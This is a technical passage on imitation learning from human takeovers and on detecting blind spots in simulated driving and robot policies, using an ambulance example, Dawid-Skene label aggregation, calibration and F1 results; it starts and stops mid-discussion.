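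The team tested both methods with a human supervisor and a one-tenth-scale robot car learning to take a sharp corner. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. HG-DAgger reached a collision-free policy sooner, after 223 recorded moments of human control compared with 311 for Expert Intervention Learning. But its final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had mostly abrupt recovery manoeuvres to copy, while Expert Intervention Learning also had examples of smooth driving from the undisturbed stretches.

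In simulation, where a program supervised the car, Expert Intervention Learning needed the fewest samples of any method tested. The researchers also varied how readily the program took over, and found that stepping in too soon kept the car out of instructive situations, while hardly ever stepping in taught it very little. A longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), added a racing game in which the supervising program scored similar-looking situations inconsistently. Both methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because some bad situations were logged as good and some good ones as bad.

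The ambulance creates the same kind of inconsistency even when the supervisor is perfect. Nine drives penalise any cost above B for "keep driving" beside a large white vehicle, and the tenth penalises any cost below B. If the program is free to set that cost, both penalties vanish only at exactly B, the borderline value, and more drives of either kind do not change this. The policy may then pull over beside ordinary vans too, since the person's one recorded action was to pull over and no record marks pulling over as unacceptable.

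A later driver study borrows the idea that the trouble starts before the takeover. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, worked with a driving function that sets a car's speed from map data. Whenever a driver pressed a pedal, their program stretched that intervention backwards along the road. A recorded point at distance d moved to

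d′ = d − 0.5(dₙ − d)

where dₙ is the distance at which the intervention ended. If a driver braked from the 200-metre mark to the 260-metre mark, the adjusted stretch began at 170 metres. The program never moved the start back by more than three seconds of driving. It then averaged the driver's speed with the original speed, because people tend to overreact when they correct a car.

The study put 43 people in a moving simulator on a winding country road. Interventions were active for 54.7% of the driving time with the original function and 23.0% with the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the original version first, so some of the change may come from practice. The program also learned from accidental interventions, which the drivers affected found irritating to undo.

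Most of these drivers wanted to brake a little later or take a bend a little faster, not to prevent an accident. An unacceptable label from such a log means that the driver would have preferred a different action, which is a very strict standard. Engineers looking for dangerous blind spots would have to separate those labels from the rest.

### When the takeover comes late

Expert Intervention Learning marks the actions in a window before each takeover as bad, so it depends on the person reacting within a known time. In the data behind *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), a study of how people correct robots, many interventions came very late in the robot's movement. With a short window, a late takeover leaves the original error marked as good enough, while a long window also marks harmless actions as bad.

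In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) marked all 30 steps before a takeover as bad and got poor results. In their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, the person rates how late each takeover was on a four-level scale.

| Level | State of the car at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear chance to finish the task |
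| 3 | The run will end unless the person acts immediately |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or the person cannot prevent the run from ending |

The level represents how much error the person tolerated before taking over. If a stretch of driving ended in a takeover at level 3, its error exceeded that tolerance. If another stretch passed without a takeover at level 1, its error stayed below that lower tolerance, so the program can rank the first stretch as worse. It does not rank them if the takeover happened at level 1 and the undisturbed stretch was at level 3, because a minor mistake that an attentive supervisor corrected may be less serious than one a distracted supervisor let pass. The absence of a takeover is therefore stronger evidence of good driving when the person was paying close attention.

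The program uses these comparisons to learn a cost for each action. If Kᵢ and Kⱼ are the total costs of two stretches, the model's probability that stretch i is the worse one is

exp(Kᵢ) / (exp(Kᵢ) + exp(Kⱼ)).

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the costs until the probabilities fit the comparisons. The formula uses only totals, so nobody has to decide in advance which step caused a takeover. Actions common in undisturbed stretches tend to get low costs, since high costs would raise the totals of those stretches too.

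The comparisons alone leave the costs too loosely defined, so the researchers added a second requirement. They altered the person's own actions by random amounts and trained the program to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. Finally, they trained the policy to copy the person wherever the person had been in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human supervisors on three simulated driving tasks. They reported termination rates, the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

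| Task | Learning from Delayed Interventions | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Intersection | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Of the three methods, Expert Intervention Learning produced the fastest car on the Highway task, but every run ended early because late takeovers had left too many risky actions marked as good enough. It did slightly better than HG-DAgger on the other two tasks, so treating the absence of a takeover as approval can still help when some takeovers are late. The Highway task had the most data, with over 2,200 takeovers, yet a third of the runs ended early even under the best of the three methods.

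The researchers asked the supervisors to react late, setting a target level of lateness that rose as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. Afterwards, the supervisors rated how late they had actually been. They also reacted late without being asked, sometimes because they were waiting to see whether the car would recover. Training on the target levels instead of the supervisors' own ratings raised the Highway termination rate from 0.34 to 0.58.

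Another test used a simulated walking robot, with a program as the supervisor because the robot is too hard for people to control. The team trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short, average and long delays before correction. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. Late corrections are therefore less useful, even when every action in them is expert.

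A delay rating does not help with the ambulance if the car cannot tell it from a van. The two stretches then have identical total costs, and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the rating. For errors that the car can perceive, collecting the rating takes little effort. Supervisors can rate their takeovers after the session, and the log needs only one more field.

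## Finding out whether the simulator or the person is wrong

A log shows where the person and the simulated policy disagree, but not which of them is right. An "unacceptable" label may mean that the car cannot sense ambulances, that it senses them but learned to ignore them, that the person likes more room beside vans, or that the person made a mistake. These causes need different remedies. If the car cannot sense ambulances but engineers assume the person made a mistake and delete the label, they lose their only evidence of the problem.

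### Sorting a conflict by cause

Engineers can work through four checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the conflicting moments to the person | The person withdraws a label | Human mistake | Correct the label and leave the policy alone |
| Ask whether the policy's action would have been fine too | The person accepts it | Harmless difference in style | Relabel the action as acceptable |
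| Search the features that the sensors supply but the policy does not use | One feature separates the acceptable labels from the unacceptable ones | A feature the system learned to ignore | Retrain with the feature, or use it to decide when to hand over control |
| Test each sensor for any trace of the difference | No trace turns up | A feature the system cannot sense | Add a sensor, or mark the perceived situation and ask for help |

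The replay is necessary because the labels alone cannot distinguish a human mistake from a missing feature. In *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, Meek (2016) gives the example of two objects with different labels, where either one label is wrong or the objects differ in a feature that the program lacks. He proposes finding the smallest set of examples that the program cannot fit, having a person recheck their labels, and adding a feature only if the person confirms the labels. This set has at most two examples for a program that copies the label of the most similar stored example, and at most n + 2 for a linear classifier with n features.

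In the car's log, the set could consist of the tenth drive and any one of the other nine. The car's record of the two moments is identical, so the person needs a full recording with sound. Replaying the recording will reveal an accidental touch of the wheel, but not a mistake the person would make again, because they will confirm the label.

The question about style matters because a correction is only a comparison. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) treat a correction as evidence that the person preferred the new movement to the robot's planned one, not that it was ideal. Such comparisons, from 876 corrections by 120 people, helped a program infer what the person wanted the robot to do. When the person and the policy both succeed at the task, that is another sign that they differ in style. Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that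 people and the final policy had different strategies partly because both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts.

### Searching for an ignored feature

If the person stands by contradictory labels, the policy's input is probably missing a feature. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) automates the search for that feature on a simulated delivery robot. Suppose the robot asks permission to open closed doors and gets as many refusals as approvals. The program finds the unused feature that correlates best with the answers, adds it to the robot's model of the person, and tests the new model on held-out records. It keeps the feature if predictions improve by a set margin and no other situation becomes unpredictable. With door size added, the robot might find that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

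The simulated human in the tests considered door size, how the door opened and visibility at crosswalks, but answered at random 5% of the time. In one building, door colour matched door size perfectly, but the program still identified the features the human actually used. It needed variety to do this. When the robot kept repeating a route with only one crosswalk, the program never identified visibility as a factor.

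Rare hazards are harder for this search to find because it starts only where the person's answers look inconsistent, and it has to tolerate some random error. If 5% of answers are random, one unacceptable label in a thousand encounters looks like noise. Engineers who suspect a rare hazard therefore have to stage it several times before the search can help.

Sometimes the policy has the right feature but learned it too narrowly. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot arm that carries coffee and has learned to avoid a laptop in one position. Someone moves the laptop, and a person pushes the arm away from it. The robot computes its confidence that it understands the push,

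β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on human effort. If the person pushed much harder than the known features can explain, β is small. The robot then repeats the calculation as if the laptop were still in its old place. If the old "distance to laptop" feature now explains the push, the robot moves that feature to the new position. If no feature does, it asks the person to teach it a new one.

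This worked in a simulation with two objects, but low confidence can also mean the robot has the wrong model of how people behave, which the method cannot detect. The robot can also make the opposite error and overlook a missing feature. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the features it has and attribute the rest to human imprecision. Only more, and more varied, human input will then reveal the missing feature.

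### Testing whether the sensors register the difference

A failed search does not prove that the difference is absent from the sensor data, since a better program might find it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, measured how much each sensor on a simulated robot arm revealed about why the arm dropped objects. They had caused each failure by introducing a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface, so they knew the correct answer. A small program identified the cause correctly 98.6% of the time from force measurements. With camera images, accuracy levelled off at about 54.5% as the programs became more capable. Always guessing the most common cause would have been right 34.7% of the time.

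Pathak and Krishna accept a high score only after three checks. The score must fall to chance when they scramble the labels, it must hold up on camera angles and scene appearances that the program has not seen, and the test data must come from separate simulation runs. For another kind of failure, a program scored 99.8% from images but only 60.5% from new camera angles, because one of the causes moved a container and the program had learned where the container appeared in the picture. They report a low score as a plateau, not as proof that the information is absent.

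For the car, engineers could stage encounters with ambulances and ordinary white vans, then train one program on the microphone recordings and another on the camera images. If either program can tell the vehicles apart and passes the checks, the car's sensors capture the difference but its policy doesn't use it. Otherwise, the best working answer is that the car cannot sense the difference.

Some causes of failure don't show up in any recording. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand and pushes a door with the other. If the key hand is late, the door stays shut however hard the other hand pushes, so the recording cannot show whether the push was also too weak. One repair policy fixed the apparent cause first, then corrected both timing and force if the door still stayed shut. It repaired 297 of 386 failures within two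 attempts, while a policy that settled on a single cause repaired 211. Engineers with two plausible explanations for a conflict can likewise try one remedy on a test track, then add the other if the first is not enough.

If the recording shows several causes of the failure, *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) has a usable rule, which is to find the first error from which the robot never recovered and classify that error by the smallest change that would have prevented it.

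### The 2019 study: which features does the person use?

Replays and staged encounters take a lot of human time. In 2019, Ramakrishnan and colleagues automated the sorting. In their example, a car can sense ambulances but has learned to ignore them, and the imagined driver has blind spots too. The method uses simulated data, which contain trucks but no ambulances, and demonstrations, which contain ambulances but no trucks because the driver avoids trucks.

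The program first learns to imitate the person by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the person's action from all the sensor data. Logistic regression is a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight. The person seems to use the features whose weights are not zero. Tree colour should get a weight of zero, since it does not help predict what the driver does.

Some of the remaining features duplicate information that the policy already has. For example, the policy may detect a car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the imitation model uses a camera. If the camera feature stayed on the list, the method would flag the policy as possibly wrong whenever a car was ahead. To prevent this, the method first measures how well the policy's own features and the new ones together predict the person's actions. It then tries leaving out each new feature in turn, retraining the model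 each time. If the best of these smaller sets predicts as well as the full set did at the start, the method drops that feature and repeats the process. It stops when every further removal would reduce accuracy. The new features that remain are the ones the policy should have used.

Removing features one at a time can discard some that matter only as a group. The researchers acknowledge this, but found that enough features remained for the method to perform well.

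### Deciding who made the error

The program next labels every situation in both sets of data, once for the system and once for the person.

| Data | What the program finds | System | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The person's predicted action is much worse than the policy's | Safe | Blind spot |
| Simulated | The person's predicted action is about as good | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrated | The actions match | Safe | Safe |
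| Demonstrated | The actions differ and an ignored feature is present | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstrated | The actions differ and no ignored feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |

In the simulated data, the program treats the policy as the expert and looks for the person's blind spots. The person never drove in the simulator, so the program uses the imitation model to predict what they would have done. It marks a human blind spot if

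Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, ĥ(s)) > ε

where π(s) is the policy's action, ĥ(s) is the person's predicted action, Q is the value that the policy learned for each action in the simulator and ε is a tolerance. Suppose a truck is alongside, staying in lane is worth 10, and the imitation model predicts a lane change worth 2. With a tolerance of 5, the loss of 8 counts as a human blind spot. A predicted action worth 9.5 would count as a difference in style.

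The demonstrations have no such values, so the program relies on the ignored features. If the person's predicted action differs from the policy's when an ambulance is in the next lane, an ignored feature is present and the program marks a blind spot of the system. If the actions differ on an empty road, the program attributes the difference to random human error but still records a human blind spot, so that the system keeps control where the person is erratic.

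The demonstrations don't show which differences from the policy are only a matter of style. If a driver changes lanes out of habit on an ordinary stretch of road, the lane change is labelled a blind spot, which does little harm because the policy's action was fine. A harmless difference beside an ambulance causes more trouble because it is counted as the system's error and leads to unnecessary handovers.

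### How common each kind of error is

Simulated data are easy to produce, so they usually far outnumber demonstrations. Suppose there are 10,000 simulated situations, 20% of them human blind spots, and 500 demonstrated ones, 10% of them blind spots of the system. If the two sets were pooled, the system's blind spots would make up only 50 of 10,500 situations, or about 0.5%, and a program trained on the pooled data would rarely predict one.

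Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead estimate the share of each kind of situation in the real world. Let h be the share of human blind spots, m the share of the system's blind spots and n the share in which either party can act safely. The simulated data contain only human blind spots and safe situations, and the demonstrations contain only the system's blind spots and safe situations. This gives

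h / (h + n) = 0.20

m / (m + n) = 0.10

h + m + n = 1.

From the first equation, h = 0.25n, and from the second, m = n/9. Substituting both into the third gives 1.361n = 1, so n is about 0.73, h about 0.18 and m about 0.08. Human blind spots therefore account for about 18% of real situations, the system's blind spots account for about 8%, and about 73% are safe for both.

The program resamples the labelled data to match these shares and trains two random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. One estimates the probability that the system has a blind spot in a given situation, and the other estimates the probability that the person has one. The system acts if its probability is no higher than the person's, and otherwise the person takes over.

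The shares are accurate only if each set of data contains blind spots as often as the corresponding part of the real world does. Staged encounters violate this assumption. If engineers stage so many ambulances that 50% of the demonstrated situations are blind spots of the system, the same equations put the system's share at 44% instead of 8%. Staged data are useful for finding the ignored feature, but engineers should calculate the shares from ordinary driving data.

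### The Catcher and highway tests

The researchers tested the method on a new version of Catcher and on the simulated highway, using programs to simulate the person. In Catcher, the fruit varied in size and colour. The system trained on red and blue fruit of a single size, so it learned to ignore size. The simulated human trained only on blue fruit, both large and small. The system therefore had a blind spot for large blue fruit, and the human had one for small red fruit. Twenty texture features differed between the simulator and the "real" game but did not affect the right action.

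On the highway, the car's sensors supplied 20 features describing trees, in addition to those for lanes and vehicles. The system's blind spots were situations with ambulances nearby, and the human's were situations with trucks.

The researchers varied the system's share of the blind spots. In both tests, handing over control earned far more reward than leaving either party in charge throughout. It earned nearly as much as a benchmark program that had learned when to hand over by trial and error in the "real" world, a method that would be too dangerous on a road. Reward on the highway fell as ambulances became more common, partly because the traffic sometimes left neither party with a safe action.

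Tree color shows why feature selection matters. The trees were green in the simulator but red in the demonstrations and the "real" world. When the researchers kept every feature, the program associated red trees with the system's blind spots. Red trees were everywhere, so it gave the human control all the time and did no better than the human alone. A detector that flags anything new would have the same weakness. With feature selection, the method did not use tree color, and it approached the benchmark once it had enough demonstrations.

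In another highway test, the simulated human had blind spots and also made random errors. Reward fell as these errors became more frequent, but the method did better than the alternatives because it had the system do more of the driving. It even beat the benchmark, which had learned with a human who made no random errors.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The method assumes that the policy is optimal inside the simulator. If the policy brakes too hard behind ordinary cars, a person who brakes smoothly will disagree with it. Because no ignored feature is present, the program will record the disagreement as a human error and leave the policy in control, even though the person drives better. Engineers can check for this problem by simulating both actions many times and comparing the results, rather than relying on the policy's value estimates. This check will not reveal errors in the simulator.

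The estimate of the person's blind spots is also partly guesswork, because the demonstrations contain no trucks and the imitation model has to extrapolate how the driver would behave beside one. In the Catcher test, the simulated human had never practised with red fruit, but a real driver who avoids trucks may still handle them well. A short drive in the simulator would be better evidence than the model's prediction.

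The equations omit situations in which both the person and the system have a blind spot, such as a large red fruit in Catcher, which combines the two unfamiliar features. Suppose such situations make up 10% of the real world and appear in neither set of data. The true shares in the example would then be about 17% human, 7% system and 66% safe, but the equations would still give 18%, 8% and 73%. The hand-over rule can also mishandle these situations because it only compares the two probabilities. If the system's chance of a blind spot is 80% and the person's is 90%, the system keeps driving. A safer rule would have the car slow down or stop when both probabilities are high.

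The most serious limitation is that the method needs useful features. If the car registers an ambulance only as a large white vehicle, the imitation model is trained on nine drives where the person kept going and one where they pulled over. It will probably predict that the person keeps going, and the mismatch disappears. If engineers used the person's actual action instead, the mismatch would remain, but the program would label it a human error because no ignored feature explains it. The method can therefore miss the system's error when the person was right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that partial information helps proportionally, so a feature that detects 30% of ambulances allows a handover for those 30%. An unexplained mismatch should go back to the person for a replay before anyone treats it as a human error.

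### Weighing the explanations together

The 2019 rules settle each mismatch separately. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, consider all of someone's errors at once. An observer who knows the true situation and the best action watches an actor, which can be a person or a machine. The observer then estimates

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, b, η)

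where D is the record of situations sᵢ and actions aᵢ, b lists the features that the actor cannot perceive and η is how often the actor picks an action at random. Errors that follow one feature make a blind spot more probable, while scattered errors make a high η more probable.

In one test, a program that could not tell red objects from green ones also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model gave the correct blind spot a probability of 70%, although it estimated the rate of random errors at 40%. A version that allowed for almost no random error did worse when the program acted at random very often, because it attributed the errors to extra blind spots.

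The second test used real people, who prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors: 7% involved the salt and sugar, and 17% had other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient. The model identified the exact set of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. The researchers caution that a blind spot and a few random errors can produce the same data as many random errors and no blind spot, in which case the answer depends on the observer's prior assumptions. The distinction still matters because labels on the two jars would address the salt and sugar errors, while forgotten ingredients call for practice or reminders.

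## Combining contradictory labels into a probability of error

Nine of the ten drives past large white vehicles have acceptable labels, so a majority vote classifies "keep driving" as safe. The proportion would be the same with 900 acceptable labels and 100 unacceptable ones, even though the car would have failed to pull over for 100 ambulances.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a situation with a given set of labels is a blind spot. This probability depends on how often each label occurs in blind spots and in safe situations.

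### Weighing labels instead of counting them

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the Dawid-Skene method for patient records in which observers make errors and the patient's true answer is unknown. The method estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together. In the car's log, a perceived situation takes the place of the patient, and its unknown true status is "blind spot" or "safe". Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the method partly because it has few quantities to estimate and works with sparse data.

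With two possible labels, there are three quantities:

- α, the share of situations that are blind spots,
- β, the share of labels that are unacceptable in a blind spot,
- σ, the share of labels that are unacceptable in a safe situation.

Suppose that α is 20%, β is 10% and σ is 1%. The unacceptable labels in safe situations might come from a driver who occasionally changes lanes out of habit. For nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable label, the calculation compares two products:

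blind spot: 0.2 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.00775

safe: 0.8 × 0.99⁹ × 0.01 = 0.00731

The probability of a blind spot is 0.00775 / (0.00775 + 0.00731), or about 0.51. Each of the nine acceptable labels lowers this probability only slightly, because an acceptable label is nearly as likely in a blind spot (0.9) as in a safe situation (0.99). The unacceptable label raises it much more because it is ten times as likely in a blind spot. If two of the ten labels were unacceptable, the probability would be 0.92.

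Labels can be useful even when nine out of ten in a blind spot are wrong. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), a statistical study of learning from wrong labels, the error rates for the two classes must add up to less than 1. In the example, the rates are 0.90 and 0.01, which add up to 0.91, so the condition holds, though not by much.

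### Estimating the rates from the labels

The values of α, β and σ are unknown in advance, so the method estimates them with expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between two calculations. Let N be the number of situations. Situation i has nᵢ labels, of which uᵢ are unacceptable, and pᵢ is the current estimate of the probability that situation i is a blind spot.

1. Start with pᵢ = uᵢ / nᵢ, the share of unacceptable labels.

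2. Estimate the three rates as if these probabilities were right:

 α = Σ pᵢ / N

 β = Σ pᵢuᵢ / Σ pᵢnᵢ

 σ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)nᵢ

3. Use the rates to recalculate each probability, leaving out the subscripts:

 p = αβᵘ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵘ / [αβᵘ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵘ + (1 − α)σᵘ(1 − σ)ⁿ⁻ᵘ]

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An invented log contains ten perceived situations with ten labels each, all from unreviewed demonstrations. Eight situations have only acceptable labels. The other two, large white vehicles and small red cars, have three unacceptable labels each. A majority vote would classify all ten situations as safe.

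| Round | α | β | σ | Blind-spot probability with 3 unacceptable labels | Blind-spot probability with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.002 | above 0.999 | 0.008 |

Each round attributes more of the unacceptable labels to the two suspect situations, which lowers σ and makes those labels stronger evidence in the next round. After three rounds the numbers barely change. The result is right about the large white vehicles but wrong about the small red cars, where the driver only changed lanes out of habit. The two situations have identical labels, so no method that uses only the counts can distinguish them.

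If the large white vehicles and the red cars had one unacceptable label each instead of three, the same procedure would lower the starting probability of 0.10, and all ten situations would end up at about 1.5%. Two unacceptable labels scattered over a hundred are about what chance would produce if every situation had the same 2% rate, so the method would find no second group. Getting the figure of 0.51 therefore requires rates learned from a larger log, in which some blind spots show up more clearly.

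Engineers can supply a few known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of labelled videos, does this by fixing the true labels of a trusted subset and using them to set the initial error rates. For the car, a staged encounter with an ambulance could establish that large white vehicles are a blind spot. The engineers would then hold the probability of that blind spot at 1 throughout, but calculate β only from ordinary drives, because the staged ones contain far too many ambulances.

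Dawid and Skene also gave each observer separate error rates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply the same pair of rates to every label, which is reasonable with a single simulated human. With several supervisors, separate rates would account for some judging more strictly than others, if their labels cover enough of the same situations.

Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority vote is greatest when error rates depend on the true class, as they do here. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which twelve annotators sorted 1,500 items in each of 60 runs. Dawid-Skene recovered 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points more true labels than majority vote when error rates depended on the true class, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more when they did not and no annotator was worse than chance.

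### When one unacceptable label is enough

When the labels come from corrections, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix σ at zero and estimate only α and β, because a supervisor who never makes a mistake never labels a safe situation unacceptable. A single unacceptable label then makes the safe product zero and the probability of a blind spot 1, however many acceptable labels there are. They also fix σ at zero for reviewed demonstrations.

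Acceptable labels can only lower the probability gradually. With α at 20% and β at 10%, ten acceptable labels leave

0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. It takes 31 acceptable labels to get below 1%. If only one large white vehicle in a thousand were an ambulance, ten acceptable labels would leave 19.8%, almost the starting value, and getting below 1% would take about 3,200.

The restriction is risky with real supervisors because one accidental touch of the wheel permanently marks a safe situation as a blind spot, and the risk grows with the size of the log. If 1% of labels in safe situations are mistaken corrections, a situation with 100 labels has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The unrestricted formula, with σ at 1%, gives a probability of only 0.02% for one unacceptable label in 100. That low figure is sensible if the label was a slip, but dangerous if the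 supervisor was reacting to a rare ambulance. Replaying the moment to the supervisor is a better way to find out which it was than choosing between the formulas. If there are too many such moments to replay, engineers could replay a sample and set σ from the share of corrections that the supervisor withdraws.

Both versions also assume that β is the same in every blind spot. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* calls errors with a fixed rate within a class class-dependent, and errors whose rates vary from case to case instance-dependent. The car's errors are instance-dependent, because ambulances make up a larger share of white vehicles near a hospital than on a country road. With a β learned near the hospital, ten quiet drives in the country would be treated as stronger evidence of safety than they are.

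An existing model called GLAD does allow for differences between cases. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the chance that a label is correct is

1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

where ability belongs to the annotator and ease to the item. This suits a blurry photograph, which makes everyone less accurate. It does not suit the ambulance. Whenever ability and ease are both positive, the formula makes a label more likely to be right than wrong, so nine acceptable labels would outweigh one unacceptable label again. The car needs a separate β for each kind of place, and with rare hazards there may be too few labels to estimate one.

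### Extending the estimates to unvisited situations

A log covers only the situations that the car met. To cover the rest, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest on the combined labels, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. The forest takes whatever the policy perceives in a situation and outputs a blind-spot score. MIT CSAIL compares the result to a heat map.

This works only if blind spots correlate with something the system can perceive. The car can't recognise an ambulance, but ambulances tend to be large and white, so a blind spot found beside one large white vehicle is evidence of a blind spot beside a slightly larger one. If emergency vehicles came in every size and colour, the classifier would have nothing to generalise from.

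Rare blind spots are also a problem because a classifier can be accurate without finding any of them. If 50 of 1,000 visited situations are blind spots, a classifier that calls everything safe is right 95% of the time. To counter this, the researchers set aside 30% of the data and then oversample the rest, repeating the blind spots until both classes are equally common. In this example, 35 blind spots and 665 safe situations are left for training, so each blind spot appears 19 times.

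The forest now trains on data in which half of the situations are blind spots, so its scores are too high when 5% of situations are blind spots in practice. To correct for this, the researchers try different cut-offs on the 300 situations set aside and keep the one that marks a fraction α of them as blind spots, where α is the share of blind spots estimated by Dawid-Skene. If α is 5%, the cut-off would mark 15 of the 300.

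Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this step calibration, but it adjusts only how many situations are marked as blind spots. In the stricter sense, a model is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A forest with a well-chosen cut-off may still give a score of 0.8 to situations that are blind spots half the time. The difference matters when engineers weigh the probability of an error against the burden of asking for help.

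Dawid-Skene's probabilities also need checking. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 39 sets of human labels and found it overconfident, while majority vote, with the share of votes as its probability, was underconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid-Skene and 12.0 for majority vote.

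A remedy called temperature scaling reduced Dawid-Skene's gap to 5.9 points. It replaces each probability p with

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

and chooses T to fit a set of cases with known answers. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Temperature scaling did little for majority vote, whose gap only fell to 10.6 points. For the car, the known answers would have to come from situations that engineers had investigated thoroughly, and a modest number would do because there is only one value to fit.

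### How well the method found blind spots

Since calling everything safe can be 95% accurate, accuracy is a poor measure here. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the F1-score, which combines precision, the share of marked situations that really are blind spots, with recall, the share of real blind spots that the system marks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are 20 blind spots and the system marks 25 situations, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67. A system that marks nothing has an F1 score of 0.

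The researchers compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote and with a classifier trained on every label without combining them, running the comparison 25 times in Catcher, the game with the bad fruit, using labels based on action mismatches. When the situations were a random sample, Dawid-Skene did much better than both alternatives, whether the judge was strict or lenient. Majority vote labelled most situations safe. With demonstrations, Dawid-Skene still did well under a strict judge, but it only equalled majority vote under a lenient one, which had extra mismatch noise. Both methods were still much better than using the labels uncombined.

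The next comparison kept Dawid-Skene and changed how the labels were collected.

| Labels from | Strict judge, visited | Strict judge, unvisited | Lenient judge, visited | Lenient judge, unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Random situations with verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
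| Random situations with mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |

Under the lenient judge, demonstrations scored 0.209 in visited situations, while random situations with the same kind of label scored 0.837, so the method can tolerate much mismatch noise if the labels are spread evenly. Corrections did best among the schemes a person could use on a road, but their score of 0.636 still means many missed blind spots or false alarms.

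Reviewing the demonstrations lowered the score to 0.084. With so few unacceptable labels left, the method underestimated α, and the classifier had little to learn from.

### Why varied demonstrations gave better labels

In those tests the simulated human always took the best action. The researchers then had it choose at random among all acceptable actions. This creates more harmless mismatches, but with 50,000 labels it raised the share of visited situations that Dawid-Skene classified correctly from 47.7% to 92.9%.

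The improvement comes from how the mismatches are distributed. On the left-hand side of Catcher, all the fruit is good and a perfect player always matches the policy. On the right, where bad fruit may fall, the policy's action is acceptable but not the best in some safe situations, so some mismatches occur. Suppose that mismatches make up 0% of labels in the safe situations on the left, 40% in the safe ones on the right and 60% in blind spots. Dawid-Skene sorts situations into two groups, and the obvious division is between situations with no mismatches and those with some, so it groups the safe situations on the right with the blind spots.

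A player who varies among acceptable actions produces mismatches everywhere. The share of mismatches might now be 50% in safe situations on both sides and 90% in blind spots, so the method finds the right two groups. With few labels, however, the two shares were hard to tell apart, so the varied demonstrations gave lower accuracy than the optimal ones.

The researchers also repeated the test with a simulated policy that had not finished training.

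| Demonstrations | Simulated policy | Accuracy of combined labels | F1, visited | F1, unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 |
| Varied | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 |
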